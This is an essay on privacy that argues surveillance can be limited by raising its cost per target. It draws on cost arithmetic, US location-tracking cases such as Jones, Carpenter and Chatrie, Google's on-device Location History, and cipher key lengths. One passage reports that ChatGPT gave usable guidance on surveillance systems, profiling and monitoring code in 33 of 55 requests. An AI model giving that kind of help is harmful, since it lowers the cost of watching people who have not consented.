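# Raising the Per-Target Cost of Surveillance as a Privacy Goal in the Age of AI

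## The argument and the arithmetic behind it

Surveillance is the systematic watching of people by someone who wants to know or influence what they do: a police force, an intelligence agency, a company, a jealous spouse. Mass surveillance means collecting or examining data about a whole population without first choosing individuals. Targeted surveillance means watching particular people whom the watcher chose in advance. For most of history few governments could afford to watch more than a chosen few, because watching one person took up the time of others. East Germany came close to an exception and paid for it in labour. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Changing Economics of Surveillance*, quotes an estimate by the writer Cory Doctorow that the Stasi, the East German secret police, had one informer for every 50 or 60 people it watched. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of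 the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, keep six or seven billion people under some kind of surveillance with a workforce that Doctorow puts at about a million, or one watcher to several thousand people. (The comparison is loose. A Stasi informer knew the people in the reports, while nobody ever looks at most of what the Five Eyes store.)

Because of that change, many security engineers and privacy lawyers argue that a protection is enough if it makes each additional person so expensive to watch that the watcher has to choose whom to watch, even if surveillance remains possible. The lawyer Jennifer Granick argued in Boston Review for making mass surveillance "difficult and expensive again" so that agencies would spend their resources on real threats. Schneier has argued for the same goal. Hardie (2016) proposed closing off attacks that are "safe, scalable, and cheap"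 in a draft for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical standards.

### Hard but possible

Hartzog and Selinger (2015) state the argument plainly in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*. Some proposals for restraining surveillance would keep certain groups from ever having certain information, some would limit what they may do with it, and others would only make it harder to get or interpret. Hartzog and Selinger think disputes about government surveillance are mostly about this last kind. Few people want to bar the police from ever reading a suspect's messages, but people do worry about how easily the police could read anyone's. The argument rests on the claim that when information takes effort to find or understand, only those who think it worth the effort will go after it. Hartzog and Selinger concede that this protection is only probable and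 that a determined, well-funded party may still get through, but they doubt that anyone has a foolproof alternative.

People in computer security have long asked for more than that. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, describes the textbook model, in which one attacker faces one defender and keeps trying until something works, so the defender must block every possible attack. This model doesn't fit a world with two billion defenders. Even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one, so most users could not each have a persistent attacker. The model also implies that an incomplete defence is worthless, which leaves no basis for preferring one partial measure to another. Herley grants that hardly anyone believes this strictly, but complains that people soften the rule with phrases like "appropriate to the assets" and never say what a defender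 may safely neglect.

Herley writes about crime for profit, where the expected gain from an attack has to exceed its cost. This condition does not apply to an intelligence agency, which does not have to make a profit. But an agency does have a budget, and the argument about surveillance depends only on that.

Encryption might look like the one place where impossibility is on offer. It isn't, quite. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, puts encryption in the same class as a fence: a barrier that raises the cost of reaching what is behind it. Nearly every cipher in everyday use has a finite number of keys, and anyone may try them all. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and each further bit doubles the number. A billion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about eleven billion years to run through them. That is a price, though one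 that nobody can pay, and it stands only as long as nobody finds a shortcut through the mathematics, steals the key, or reads the message on the phone where someone typed it. (The real exception is the one-time pad, which needs a random key as long as the message and never used again. Few people can live with that.)

In privacy law, practical obscurity is the protection a person has because finding or connecting available facts about them takes too much work. In the United States, the idea starts with a 1989 Supreme Court case, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, about FBI rap sheets, which gather a person's arrests and convictions in one place. Much of that information was already in public courthouse files, but the Court recognised a privacy interest in keeping it scattered and held that the FBI did not have to give inquirers its compilation.

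Surden's term, a structural privacy right, covers protection that comes from physical or technical difficulty rather than law. People build some of these barriers deliberately, such as fences and ciphers, but many are accidents of the technology of the day. Surden's example is the bank details and social security numbers buried in paper court records. Finding them meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the files and reading through thousands of pages. Legislatures didn't need to forbid this because it was too much work for almost anyone to do. When courts put searchable documents online, the protection disappeared without any change in the law. Surden stresses how abrupt such losses are, and arithmetic suggests why. A search that costs $500 or even $50 per person is too expensive to run on a whole city, but one that costs five cents is not. American lawyers have since built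 on the idea in disputes over location tracking.

### The cost model

Suppose a watcher has a budget B. Part of it goes on a fixed cost F, which the watcher pays once to gain a capability, however many people the watcher then uses it on: a tap on a cable, a network of cameras, a team to write the software. The rest goes on the per-target cost c, the price of adding one more person to those the watcher already covers. Economists call this marginal cost. The number of people the watcher can cover is then

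N = (B − F) / c

and the average cost of each is

F/N + c.

As N grows, the first term of the average shrinks because the same outlay is spread over more people (amortisation), but the second term does not. In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) priced several ways of following a suspect. They left out equipment costs because these are amortised, and counted only the costs that each investigation added.

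A hypothetical example shows how differently F and c affect coverage. An agency has $100 million, a system that costs $40 million to build (F), and a per-target cost of one cent (c). It can cover six billion people. If the system cost $80 million instead, the agency could still cover two billion. If the system cost $40 million but the per-target cost rose to $1,000, the agency could cover only 60,000.

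A higher fixed cost F stops a watcher altogether only if F exceeds anything the watcher will ever be able to raise. Otherwise it only delays the watcher. An agency that saves its whole annual budget B waits F/B years, and afterwards it can watch B/c people every year, where c is the cost per target. Raising F lengthens the wait but doesn't change how many people the agency can then watch each year. Delay is still useful, especially against small or poor watchers, and a defence that makes the capability obsolete, so that the watcher has to keep buying it again, is better than delay. But for a rich and patient watcher, the number of people it can watch is limited by c.

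Herley distinguishes between attacks in much the same way. In a scalable attack, such as spam or a computer worm, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost (C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)). In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. Herley includes here any attack that needs research on the victim, patient conversation or physical closeness. Mass surveillance has to be scalable, so a watcher who faces a high c always has a reason to automate, spending more on F to lower c. Raising c therefore protects people only until someone can automate the extra work.

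A watcher who pays for each target also has to choose whom to target. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* points out that such an attacker needs victims of above-average value and needs that value to be visible from outside, which it usually isn't. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The signs the attacker relies on must then be about 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. Few tests in any field are that accurate, so most people worth attacking escape.

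This helps ordinary people a good deal but hardly helps known dissidents, since the government already has their names. Advocates of raising costs mostly accept that, because they expect targeted surveillance to remain. Cheap mass collection poses a more awkward problem, because agencies can use it to choose their targets. TechCentral notes that they use metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said) to pick out people of interest and decide when to escalate. So a low c for one kind of data helps agencies decide where to spend money on surveillance with a high c.

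### Four stages, and the one that AI cuts first

The per-target cost is the sum of what the watcher pays to gain access to a person's data or device, collect the data, review it, and act on the result. The most expensive stage largely determines how many people the watcher can afford to target, so savings on the other stages make little difference.

Collection became cheap before AI had much to do with it. The Next Web (2015) cites an estimate that storing every phone call made in the Bahamas, which has about 320,000 people, would cost the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, at least $3.4 million a year, or about $11 per person. That excludes processing, which for a long time had to be done by people. If each resident accounts for ten minutes of calls a day, listening once to a day's calls would take about 53,000 hours. That would require about 6,700 employees working eight-hour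 shifts, or one for every 48 residents, which is roughly the Stasi's ratio. An older figure in Reason puts the average cost of an American wiretap at about $50,000, much of it presumably for labor.

Large language models (LLMs) are AI models that learn from very large amounts of text and can read, summarise and search it. In surveillance, they replace human listeners with computer time. They cut review first because it consists of reading and listening, unlike breaking into a locked phone or sending officers to a door. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of maintaining large-scale surveillance.

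AI may also lower the fixed cost by supplying expertise that a watcher would otherwise have to hire. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gave usable guidance in response to 33 of 55 direct requests for help with surveillance. The requests included system designs, methods of profiling individuals and code for monitoring, and one concerned face recognition across 500 simultaneous camera feeds. The experiment measured what a chatbot will explain, not how much money the explanation saves. According to the paper, researchers have given surveillance less empirical attention than other harms from LLMs.

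The last stage, acting on the result, is easy to forget. Herley's example is bank fraud. Criminals can steal passwords in bulk, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so the thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on by some irreversible route. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits the business, and cheaper password theft would hardly enlarge it. The need for arrests, interviews and trials limits a police force in a similar way. It does not limit a government that is content to refuse visas or block accounts by computer, and it matters least where people censor themselves because they think someone may be watching, since then nobody has to act.

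### Costs other than money

Surveillance also involves paperwork, waiting and risk for the watcher. Hartzog and Selinger treat both a warrant requirement and strong encryption as friction that makes surveillance less convenient. Such friction can be fixed (F) or per-target (c). A warrant that names one person is a per-target cost, and it limits even an agency with unlimited funds because a judge can review only so many applications in a day. A single order that covers all of a company's customers is a fixed cost, which the agency can spread across all of them.

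The IAB separates passive attacks, which only copy traffic and which nobody at either end can detect, from active attacks, which alter the traffic and may reveal the attacker. Suppose an active method has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery each time it is used, and a single discovery ruins it permanently. If an agency uses it on 100 people, the chance that it stays secret is about 90 per cent, but with 10,000 people the chance falls to about one in 22,000. A risk that the agency can accept for a few targets therefore rules out using the method on a population. A defence that forces watchers from passive to active methods can greatly increase their risk of exposure even if it doesn't increase their spending.

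*Unilateral Invasions of Privacy* (2025) argues that would-be invaders are quite sensitive to changes in their own costs and benefits, while the people they watch often find it so hard to protect themselves that their incentives matter little. If so, imposing costs on watchers by default will protect privacy more than advising the public will.

### McCarthy's $10,000 a day

In 2014 Smári McCarthy, a software developer and founding member of the Icelandic Pirate Party, estimated what surveillance cost per internet user, as Motherboard's *To Stop Dragnet Surveillance, Make It Cost $10,000 Per Person, Per Day* reported. McCarthy guessed that the NSA and its Five Eyes partners needed about $120 billion a year, which is $48 a year, or $0.13 a day, for each of 2.5 billion internet users. McCarthy wanted to raise the daily figure to $10,000 within five years, with an interim target of $1. The same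 budget comes to about $329 million a day, which would cover 329 million people at $1 each but only some 33,000 at $10,000.

The budget is a guess, and probably a high one. The Watson Institute puts the entire American intelligence budget at about $80 billion in 2020, which pays for much besides watching the internet. The 2.5 billion is a rough count of users, and using it assumes that the agencies watch all of them equally. The $10,000 is only a goal. These uncertainties don't much affect the argument. With a budget of $40 billion, the present cost would be four cents a day, and meeting the goal would limit surveillance to about 11,000 people.

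McCarthy treats all cost as per-target cost, setting F at zero and dividing the whole budget by the number of people. But an agency does not need another cable tap or data centre for each new user, and if nine-tenths of the budget were fixed, adding one more person would cost little over a cent a day. An agency that spent its $120 billion on 33,000 people would meet McCarthy's goal exactly, yet might still be able to add anybody else for a cent. A goal of this kind therefore has to be set for c, the cost of adding one more person, rather than for the average.

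McCarthy's two technical remedies also differ in which cost they raise. The first was to spread email over many more providers, since about ten companies handled 90 to 95 per cent of it. This mainly multiplies fixed costs, because an agency needs a tap for each provider, and it approaches a per-target cost only when the providers are very small. The second was to encrypt most traffic, so that tapping undersea cables would yield nothing an agency could afford to decipher. This raises the per-target cost, c, directly, and McCarthy expected agencies to fall back on "bugs and malware in specific systems". Motherboard thought the goal unlikely but the thought experiment worthwhile, which seems fair.

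In *Surveillance Too Cheap to Meter*, the Danish programmer Poul-Henning Kamp argues that cryptography cannot help "even a little bit" against surveillance and that only a stiff tax on surveillance data would. A mobile network has to know where every phone is in order to route calls to it, so it produces location records automatically. Storing them costs next to nothing, and the companies would have to spend money to stop collecting them. Kamp's argument is hard to rebut for location records, because access and collection are already free and encryption on the phone doesn't change that. But it goes too far for the contents of messages, because encryption does raise the cost of reading them. A phone's messages can be very expensive to read even when its location is almost free to track. To judge whether a defence will hold, one has to ask what one more target costs, which stage sets that cost,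 and whether the defence acts on that stage.

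## Tracking people's location, from police cars to phone records

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court had to decide whether American investigators had conducted a "search" when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In most criminal investigations, this means that the police must first get a warrant by showing a judge that they have probable cause, a fair likelihood of finding evidence. If what the police do is not a search, they need nobody's permission and can do it to anyone. Since the 1960s, the Court has treated an intrusion on a "reasonable expectation of privacy" as a search.

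All nine justices agreed that the investigators had conducted a search, but they disagreed about why. Justice Scalia, writing for five, relied on the trespass of physically attaching something to the car. Justice Alito, writing for the other four, relied on cost. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car constantly for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and few investigations could have justified the expense. Justice Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices now thought that people could have a right to privacy in their movements on public roads.

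Alito gave no figures, and said only that the tracking had become a search before the four weeks were up. Bankston and Soltani quote the law professor Stephen Henderson's complaint that this was "an empirical opinion without any empirics", and they set out to supply some figures.

### What it costs to follow someone

In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani traces the project to a congressional hearing at which Representative Gowdy asked the lawyer Catherine Crump how GPS tracking differed from following someone on the street. One way to answer is to compare what each costs. Bankston and Soltani assumed a case like Jones, in which federal agents follow a vehicle continuously and secretly through a city and its suburbs. They started with the cost of an FBI agent, who receives about $130,962 a year in pay and benefits for 2,600 hours of work, or about $50 an hour.

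A single agent on foot is cheap, but the suspect will soon notice the agent or get away. Five agents therefore form a "surveillance box", positioned so that one can follow whichever way the suspect goes. This costs $250 an hour on foot or $275 in five cars. A beeper, a radio transmitter that agents can follow from two to four miles away, reduces the team to two agents in one car, plus four agent-hours to fit and remove the device. A Stingray, which imitates a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their location, also needs two agents in a car. A GPS device takes the same four agent-hours to fit and remove, but then needs only a $40 monthly subscription. If a phone company does the tracking, the agents pay only its fee.

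| Method | One day | 28 days | Per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $1,200 | $33,600 | $50.00 |
| One car, two agents | $2,520 | $70,560 | $105.00 |
| Five agents on foot, covert | $6,000 | $168,000 | $250.00 |
| Five cars, covert | $6,600 | $184,800 | $275.00 |
| Beeper | $2,720 | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| Stingray | $2,520 | $70,560 | $105.00 |
| GPS device | $240 | $240 | $0.36 |
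| Phone company (T-Mobile) | $100 | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| Phone company (AT&T) | $125 | $800 | $1.19 |
| Phone company (Sprint) | $30 | $30 | $0.04 |

Tracking someone for four weeks with five cars costs 770 times as much as with a GPS device, and using a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much. The cost drops sharply once nobody has to stay on duty. At the time of the Jones ruling, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS devices in use. To follow 3,000 people with five agents each, it would have needed 15,000 agents working around the clock, more than the 13,785 it employed. With agents working their normal 50-hour weeks, it would have needed about 50,000.

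The phone companies' figures are prices from August 2009, not the companies' own costs. American law lets the companies recover only their reasonable expenses, yet T-Mobile charged 93 times as much as Sprint for four weeks of tracking. The per-target cost to the police therefore depended partly on the suspect's phone company.

Besides equipment, Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of reviewing the data, which matters more. Agents who tail a suspect see what the suspect does as it happens, but someone has to read a GPS log afterwards. Suppose an agent needs ten hours to go through a month of records, at $50 an hour. The GPS total would rise from $240 to $740 and Sprint's from $30 to $530. Following a suspect with five cars would then cost about 350 times as much as Sprint's tracking, instead of 6,160 times. Review would make up 94 per cent of the Sprint total, so by 2009 the main remaining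 expense was paying someone to read the records. That expense protects location less than it protects phone calls, because ordinary software can sort times and coordinates, and a database query can find which phones were near a bank at five o'clock.

### The tenfold rule

Bankston and Soltani drew a rule of thumb from these estimates: if a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the same surveillance cost before, using it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Fourth Amendment applies. They took part of the reasoning from Surden, who argues that when technology removes a practical barrier, policymakers should consider replacing it with a legal one.

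The other part comes from the law professor Orin Kerr, whose *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) argued that courts respond to new technology by trying to restore the earlier balance of power between the police and the public. The adjustment works in both directions. *Equilibrium Adjustment and Second Amendment Doctrine* (Duke Center for Firearms Law, 2020) explains that the Supreme Court generally lowers Fourth Amendment protection when technology makes evidence much harder to get. Kerr's *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* (2012) found the same method in all three main Jones opinions, although Scalia wanted to preserve the privacy of 1791 and Alito that of the "pre-computer age". The theory lacked a measure of how far the balance had shifted. Another law professor, Paul Ohm, had suggested that solving a crime should take as long on average as it used to. Bankston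 and Soltani thought that the price of a technique would be easier to establish.

Their rule fits the earlier cases. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court held that following a beeper along public roads was not a search, and a beeper cuts the hourly cost of covert pursuit by only about 60 per cent. But Bankston and Soltani derived the rule from these cases, so fitting them is a weak test of it. *The Emerging Principles of Fourth Amendment Privacy* (Tokson, 2020) provides better evidence that cost matters to judges. It analysed the 50 rulings that the Supreme Court had made under the reasonable-expectation standard and found that three considerations explained nearly all of them: how intimate the place or thing was, how much information the police sought, and how much the investigation cost. The Court was more likely to call a method a search if it was cheaper. Cost rarely decided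 a case alone, because at least two of the three considerations usually had to favour calling the method a search, and Bankston and Soltani don't claim that cost alone should decide.

Bankston and Soltani concede that their tenfold threshold is "somewhat arbitrary", but argue that it gives courts a clear test of whether surveillance has become radically cheaper. The test is less clear than it looks, because the ratio depends on how long the tracking lasts. On their figures, a GPS device costs $240 even for an afternoon, while a beeper costs $200 plus $105 an hour, so the beeper becomes ten times as expensive only after about 21 hours. Shorter GPS tracking would not be a search under the rule. They say that the rule covers phone tracking of any length, but they compare hourly averages over at least a full day. At the companies' minimum charges, two hours of tracking would cost $125 through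 AT&T and $30 through Sprint, compared with $410 for a beeper, so a court applying the rule would protect Sprint's customers but not AT&T's.

The choice of baseline causes more trouble. Bankston and Soltani compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, which for GPS means the beeper, and they put GPS and phone tracking in the same generation. Kerr concedes that judges can choose different reference points and reach different results, and considers this acceptable in a theory that describes how judges reason. Such variation is harder to accept in a rule built on a number. And because each technique is compared only with the previous generation, three generations that each cut the cost to a fifth would make surveillance 125 times cheaper without triggering the rule. Tokson warns that basing a broad rule on a technique's cost is risky because the cost can change dramatically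 over time.

Critics also say that such a rule penalises the police for doing their job well. The Court in Knotts had refused to equate police efficiency with unconstitutionality. Simmons (2013), in *Ending the Zero-Sum Game*, rejects the idea that every gain for the police is a loss for everyone else, and treats criminal justice as an industry that can become more productive. Jotwell, the legal scholarship review site, contrasts his later book *Smart Surveillance* with the work of the many scholars who want maximum protection whenever technology helps the police. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome efficiency and object only to radical increases in police power without new legal limits. They could have added that calling GPS tracking a search doesn't forbid it, and that police who get a warrant still pay $240 instead of $184,800. The police lose that saving only when they can't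 show probable cause, which is a real loss early in an investigation, when they may have little more than a hunch.

### Records of where everyone has been

The table doesn't show that police using a GPS device or beeper have to choose the suspect before the tracking starts. Phone companies keep records of where their customers' phones have been, so police can choose a suspect later and still look up where that person's phone had been, which they couldn't do with any number of cars.

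For a long time the law did little to stop the police from collecting such records. Under the third-party doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a business take the risk that the business will pass it to the government, so obtaining it from the business does not legally count as a search. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

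In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to phone companies' location records. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores had obtained records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records contained about 101 location points a day, each placing the phone within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. The majority reasoned that people can hardly live without a phone, so they do not share their location in any ordinary sense, and that the records let the police trace anyone's past movements cheaply with "just the click of a button".

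The *Carpenter* majority quoted Alito's remark in *Jones* that long surveillance used to be costly and therefore rare. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports that Kerr sees the decision as proof that equilibrium-adjustment is "now the Supreme Court's adopted methodology". The Court did not decide whether police need a warrant to get less than seven days of records, or to get records for every phone in an area.

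### The geofence warrant

Requests of that kind were already multiplying. A geofence is a boundary drawn on a map, and a geofence warrant orders a company to reveal which phones were inside the boundary at a certain time. Google was the obvious company to ask because over 500 million people had switched on its Location History service, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes and could locate it to within 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to figures in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). EFF, an American digital-rights group, noted that geofence warrants at one point made up a quarter of all warrants Google received.

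The Chatrie case began with a robbery. On 20 May 2019 a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Cameras and witnesses placed the robber at the corner of a church beforehand, apparently talking on a phone, but the police got no further. On 14 June they obtained a geofence warrant for a circle of 150 metres around the credit union. They carried it out in three steps, following a procedure that Google had worked out with law enforcement:

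1. Google supplied the locations of every phone recorded inside the circle during the hour around the robbery, without names. There were 19 users.
2. The police picked nine of the 19, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including those outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google supplied their names and contact details. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight after it.

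In the previous section's cost model, a warrant is a fixed cost for each crime scene, so the cost per person falls as the search covers more people. If the paperwork takes an officer ten hours, worth $500 at the FBI rate, each of the 19 users costs the police about $26. Including a twentieth user, or drawing a circle with 200 people in it, would add almost nothing to the total. Google had to search its whole database to find the 19, so the cost to the police per user searched would be one ten-thousandth of a cent.

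Only the second and third steps limited how many people the police examined closely, and the warrant gave them little guidance on whom to pick. Justice Jackson noted in a concurrence that officers had first asked for the additional data and account details of all 19 users, and had narrowed the list only because Google insisted, which it had no duty to keep doing.

### What the Court decided in Chatrie

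On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, said that Location History deserved at least as much protection as the records in Carpenter. It was more precise and recorded people's location more often, about 720 times a day. It was also more personal, since people used it as a diary of where they had been.

The government had argued that two hours of data were too little to count. Kagan replied that two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally, and that a time limit would be unworkable. If six hours were exempt, she asked, could an officer request data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.? The government had also argued that users chose to switch the service on. Kagan pointed out that Google had repeatedly prompted them to do so and had warned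 Android users that their devices might not "work correctly" without it. She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves choosing to use some service. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have relied on property law, treating the records as Chatrie's own "effects", which the Fourth Amendment protects by name.

Alito, whose Jones opinion had emphasized the cost of surveillance, dissented. The two positions are consistent, since the Jones opinion had accepted short-term monitoring on public streets. Alito argued that the third-party doctrine applied because Chatrie had voluntarily given Google the data, and because two hours of location data around a public place reveal far less about someone than a week of data does. Alito also complained that the Court was giving an advisory opinion about an obsolete procedure, because the evidence would almost certainly remain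 admissible whatever the Court decided. Under the "good-faith exception", courts generally admit evidence that officers obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant, even if the warrant later proves invalid. Carpenter himself had ultimately lost for the same reason. Justice Barrett did not object to the Carpenter decision or to hearing Chatrie's case, but agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements that he had voluntarily disclosed.

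Gorsuch, though on the winning side, raised the hardest question about Kagan's reasoning when he asked why an hour or two of digital tracking invades someone's privacy if an officer could lawfully tail the same person for as long. The difference is hard to see in Chatrie's case alone, but the argument from cost supplies one, because an officer who tails one person can't also follow everybody else. The police would have had to tail everyone who might pass the credit union, starting before the robbery, to learn what Google's database revealed. Kagan gave a similar answer, that the police could pick any two hours from a record of everybody's movements, so the shortness of the extract did little to limit their power.

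As Alito pointed out, that reasoning is hard to confine to location. Bank records can show which political groups people support and which clinics they visit, and the police can also get them quickly and cheaply, but under Miller those records are still unprotected. Alito also asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and Kagan's opinion gives no clear way to tell whether they are protected. It also doesn't contain a price or a ratio of the kind Bankston and Soltani had proposed.

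### The warrant and the database

The decision raises the cost of surveillance less than it might seem to, because the police in Chatrie already had a warrant, as did the police behind the 11,000 requests of 2020. The Court usefully stopped police from making such requests without a warrant in future, but it added nothing to the cost of a request like the one in Midlothian.

Whether the cost rises depends on questions that the Court left to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether the warrant met the requirements of probable cause and particularity at each step. Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that it failed at the second and third steps, because no judge had checked whom the police picked. If other judges agree, the police will have to justify each further group of people, and the legal cost will begin to rise with the number of people they examine. Chatrie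 wanted the courts to go further and treat the warrant as a "general warrant", an order to search without limits, since Google had to look through all its users to find 19. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, already takes that view of geofence warrants. The argument would also rule out "tower dumps", in which a phone company lists every phone that connected to a mast, and orders to identify everyone who searched for a certain phrase. (Chatbot histories could raise the same question.)

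Google had already removed the database. In December 2023 Marlo McGriff, the director of product for Google Maps, announced that Location History records would stay on each user's device by default, as Daring Fireball's *Google to Change How It Handles Location History Data* (2023) reported. Users could keep a backup on Google's servers, but 9to5Google's *Google will store Location History, Maps Timeline on your device for privacy* reported that it would be end-to-end encrypted, so only the user's devices could read it. SiliconANGLE's *Google Maps receives privacy upgrades reportedly designed to end geofence warrants* (2023) cites a Forbes report in which a Google employee said that ending geofence warrants was "explicitly" the purpose.

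*Google Maps Timeline Data to be Stored Locally on Your Device* (The Hacker News, June 2024) gave 1 December 2024 as the date the move would take effect, but the Supreme Court, relying on a brief from Google, dates it to July 2025. A gradual rollout would probably explain the difference. Google now says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for Location History.

The information still exists, but nobody can search it all at once. If the police suspect a particular person, they can get a warrant for that person's phone, seize it, unlock it and read the location record. They have to repeat those steps for every phone. If they have no suspect, they can't know which phones were near the credit union until they open them. Suppose 10,000 people might have been there and opening each phone costs $1,000. The search that took $500 of paperwork in 2019 would now cost $10 million, and the police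 would need probable cause for each phone, which makes the technique impractical.

Google also cut how long it keeps the records by default from 18 months to three, according to EPIC's *Google's Location Data Policy Update*. That change alone would not have helped Chatrie, because the police applied for their warrant 25 days after the robbery.

On-device storage raises the per-target cost far more than the Court's ruling does, and it arrived sooner. The Court ruled seven years after the robbery, when the procedure was already obsolete. Kerr considers judicial delay an important precondition for successful equilibrium-adjustment, presumably because judges who wait understand the technology better. But during this delay the police carried out thousands of searches whose legality was unsettled.

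The weakness of Google's remedy is that the company can reverse it whenever it likes, while the ruling binds the police whichever company holds the data. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, was sceptical of the announcement because, in its view, Google had broken promises it made in 2022 about location data. In EPIC's notice of a *Bloomberg Law* report (2023), EPIC lawyer Sara Geoghegan pointed out that nobody outside the company knew whether Google would still have unencrypted location data from its other products. Google's terms said that it might collect location from searches and other apps even when users had switched Location History off.

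Other companies hold location data too. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have received geofence warrants, although in 2025 a Fourth Circuit judge described Google as the only company known to respond to them. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose apps collect precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company may keep them. After Chatrie, the police would normally need a warrant to demand those records, but the ruling doesn't address whether they may buy location data from brokers.

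Phone companies cannot follow Google's example so easily, because their networks must locate phones to work. People's main protection is that the records are imprecise. The circle in Midlothian covered less than three hundredths of a square mile, while the areas in Carpenter were about five to 150 times as large. A tower dump for the Midlothian robbery would probably have produced many more than 19 phones, and the police would have had to work out which mattered. This protection lasts only as long as the records stay imprecise and take effort to sort through.

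## Ciphers built to be broken at a price

Google made location records expensive to search by moving them onto its users' phones, but it couldn't choose how expensive. A cipher's designer can set the cost of breaking it much more precisely. Since the 1990s, governments and cryptographers have tried several times to find a cost high enough to stop an agency from reading everybody's messages but low enough to let it read a suspect's.

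### Key length as a price

In a symmetric cipher, the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a message. An eavesdropper who knows no shortcut has to try half of the possible keys on average, so each extra bit in the key doubles the work.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, put dollar figures on this. American rules at the time generally limited exported mass-market software to 40-bit keys, while DES, the American government's standard cipher, used 56 bits. With programmable chips that anyone could buy, finding a 40-bit key cost about 8 cents and a 56-bit key about $5,000. With custom-made chips, which only a large organisation could commission, the prices fell to a tenth of a cent and $38. (Two French students had paid nothing at all. They recovered a 40-bit Netscape key in a few days on their school's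 idle computers.)

Each price is a share of the cost of a machine that searches for keys continuously for three years. Every search uses up some of the machine's working life, much as every suspect uses up some of an agent's hours, so the machine is not simply a fixed cost. Buying twice as many chips halves the time per key and leaves the cost per key unchanged. The table shows what a $300 million machine built from custom chips could do in a year. The figures for 64 and 90 bits are calculated from the others by doubling the work for each added bit.

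| Key length | Cost per key | Keys found in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | $0.001 | 160 billion |
| 56 bits | $38 | 2.6 million |
| 64 bits | $9,700 | 10,000 |
| 75 bits | $19 million | 5 |
| 90 bits | $650 billion | one every 6,500 years |

The owner of this machine could read practically every intercepted message if the keys were 40 bits long, but only about 7,200 a day if they were 56 bits. Having to choose which messages to open is roughly what advocates of raising costs want. But if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, as Blaze and colleagues assumed, the cost of breaking a 56-bit key would fall from $38 to about 37 cents in ten years. They therefore added 14 bits to cover 20 years of progress and recommended at least 90. Even that recommendation assumes that nobody finds a shortcut through the cipher, which they noted cryptographers would consider rash.

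Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so a shorter key saves users almost nothing. If an agency can afford to break a cipher, someone has usually made it that weak on purpose.

### Giving the government part of the key

The Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration promoted from 1993 for encrypted telephones, was the American government's best-known attempt to secure access. It used 80-bit keys, and two government bodies each kept part of a further key that could unlock them, an arrangement called key escrow. An agency with both parts needed some paperwork but hardly any computing to gain access. According to *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026), the plan failed mainly because of organised opposition and the industry's fear of losing foreign customers, who would not want a product that only Washington could open.

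In 1995 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed partial key escrow, in which the government holds only some of the bits of each key and has to search for the rest. Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser developed the idea in *Verifiable Partial Key Escrow* (1997). They worried that an untrustworthy government might replace a trustworthy one and recover every citizen's key at once. If recovering each key still took a lot of computation, the new government could recover them only slowly.

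Bellare and Goldwasser also found a problem they called early recovery. In some schemes, an agency could do the long search for each key before it received the escrowed bits. It could do this for the whole population, then read everybody's messages as soon as it obtained those bits. To prevent this, a scheme has to make the search for a key impossible to start until the agency has that key's escrowed bits.

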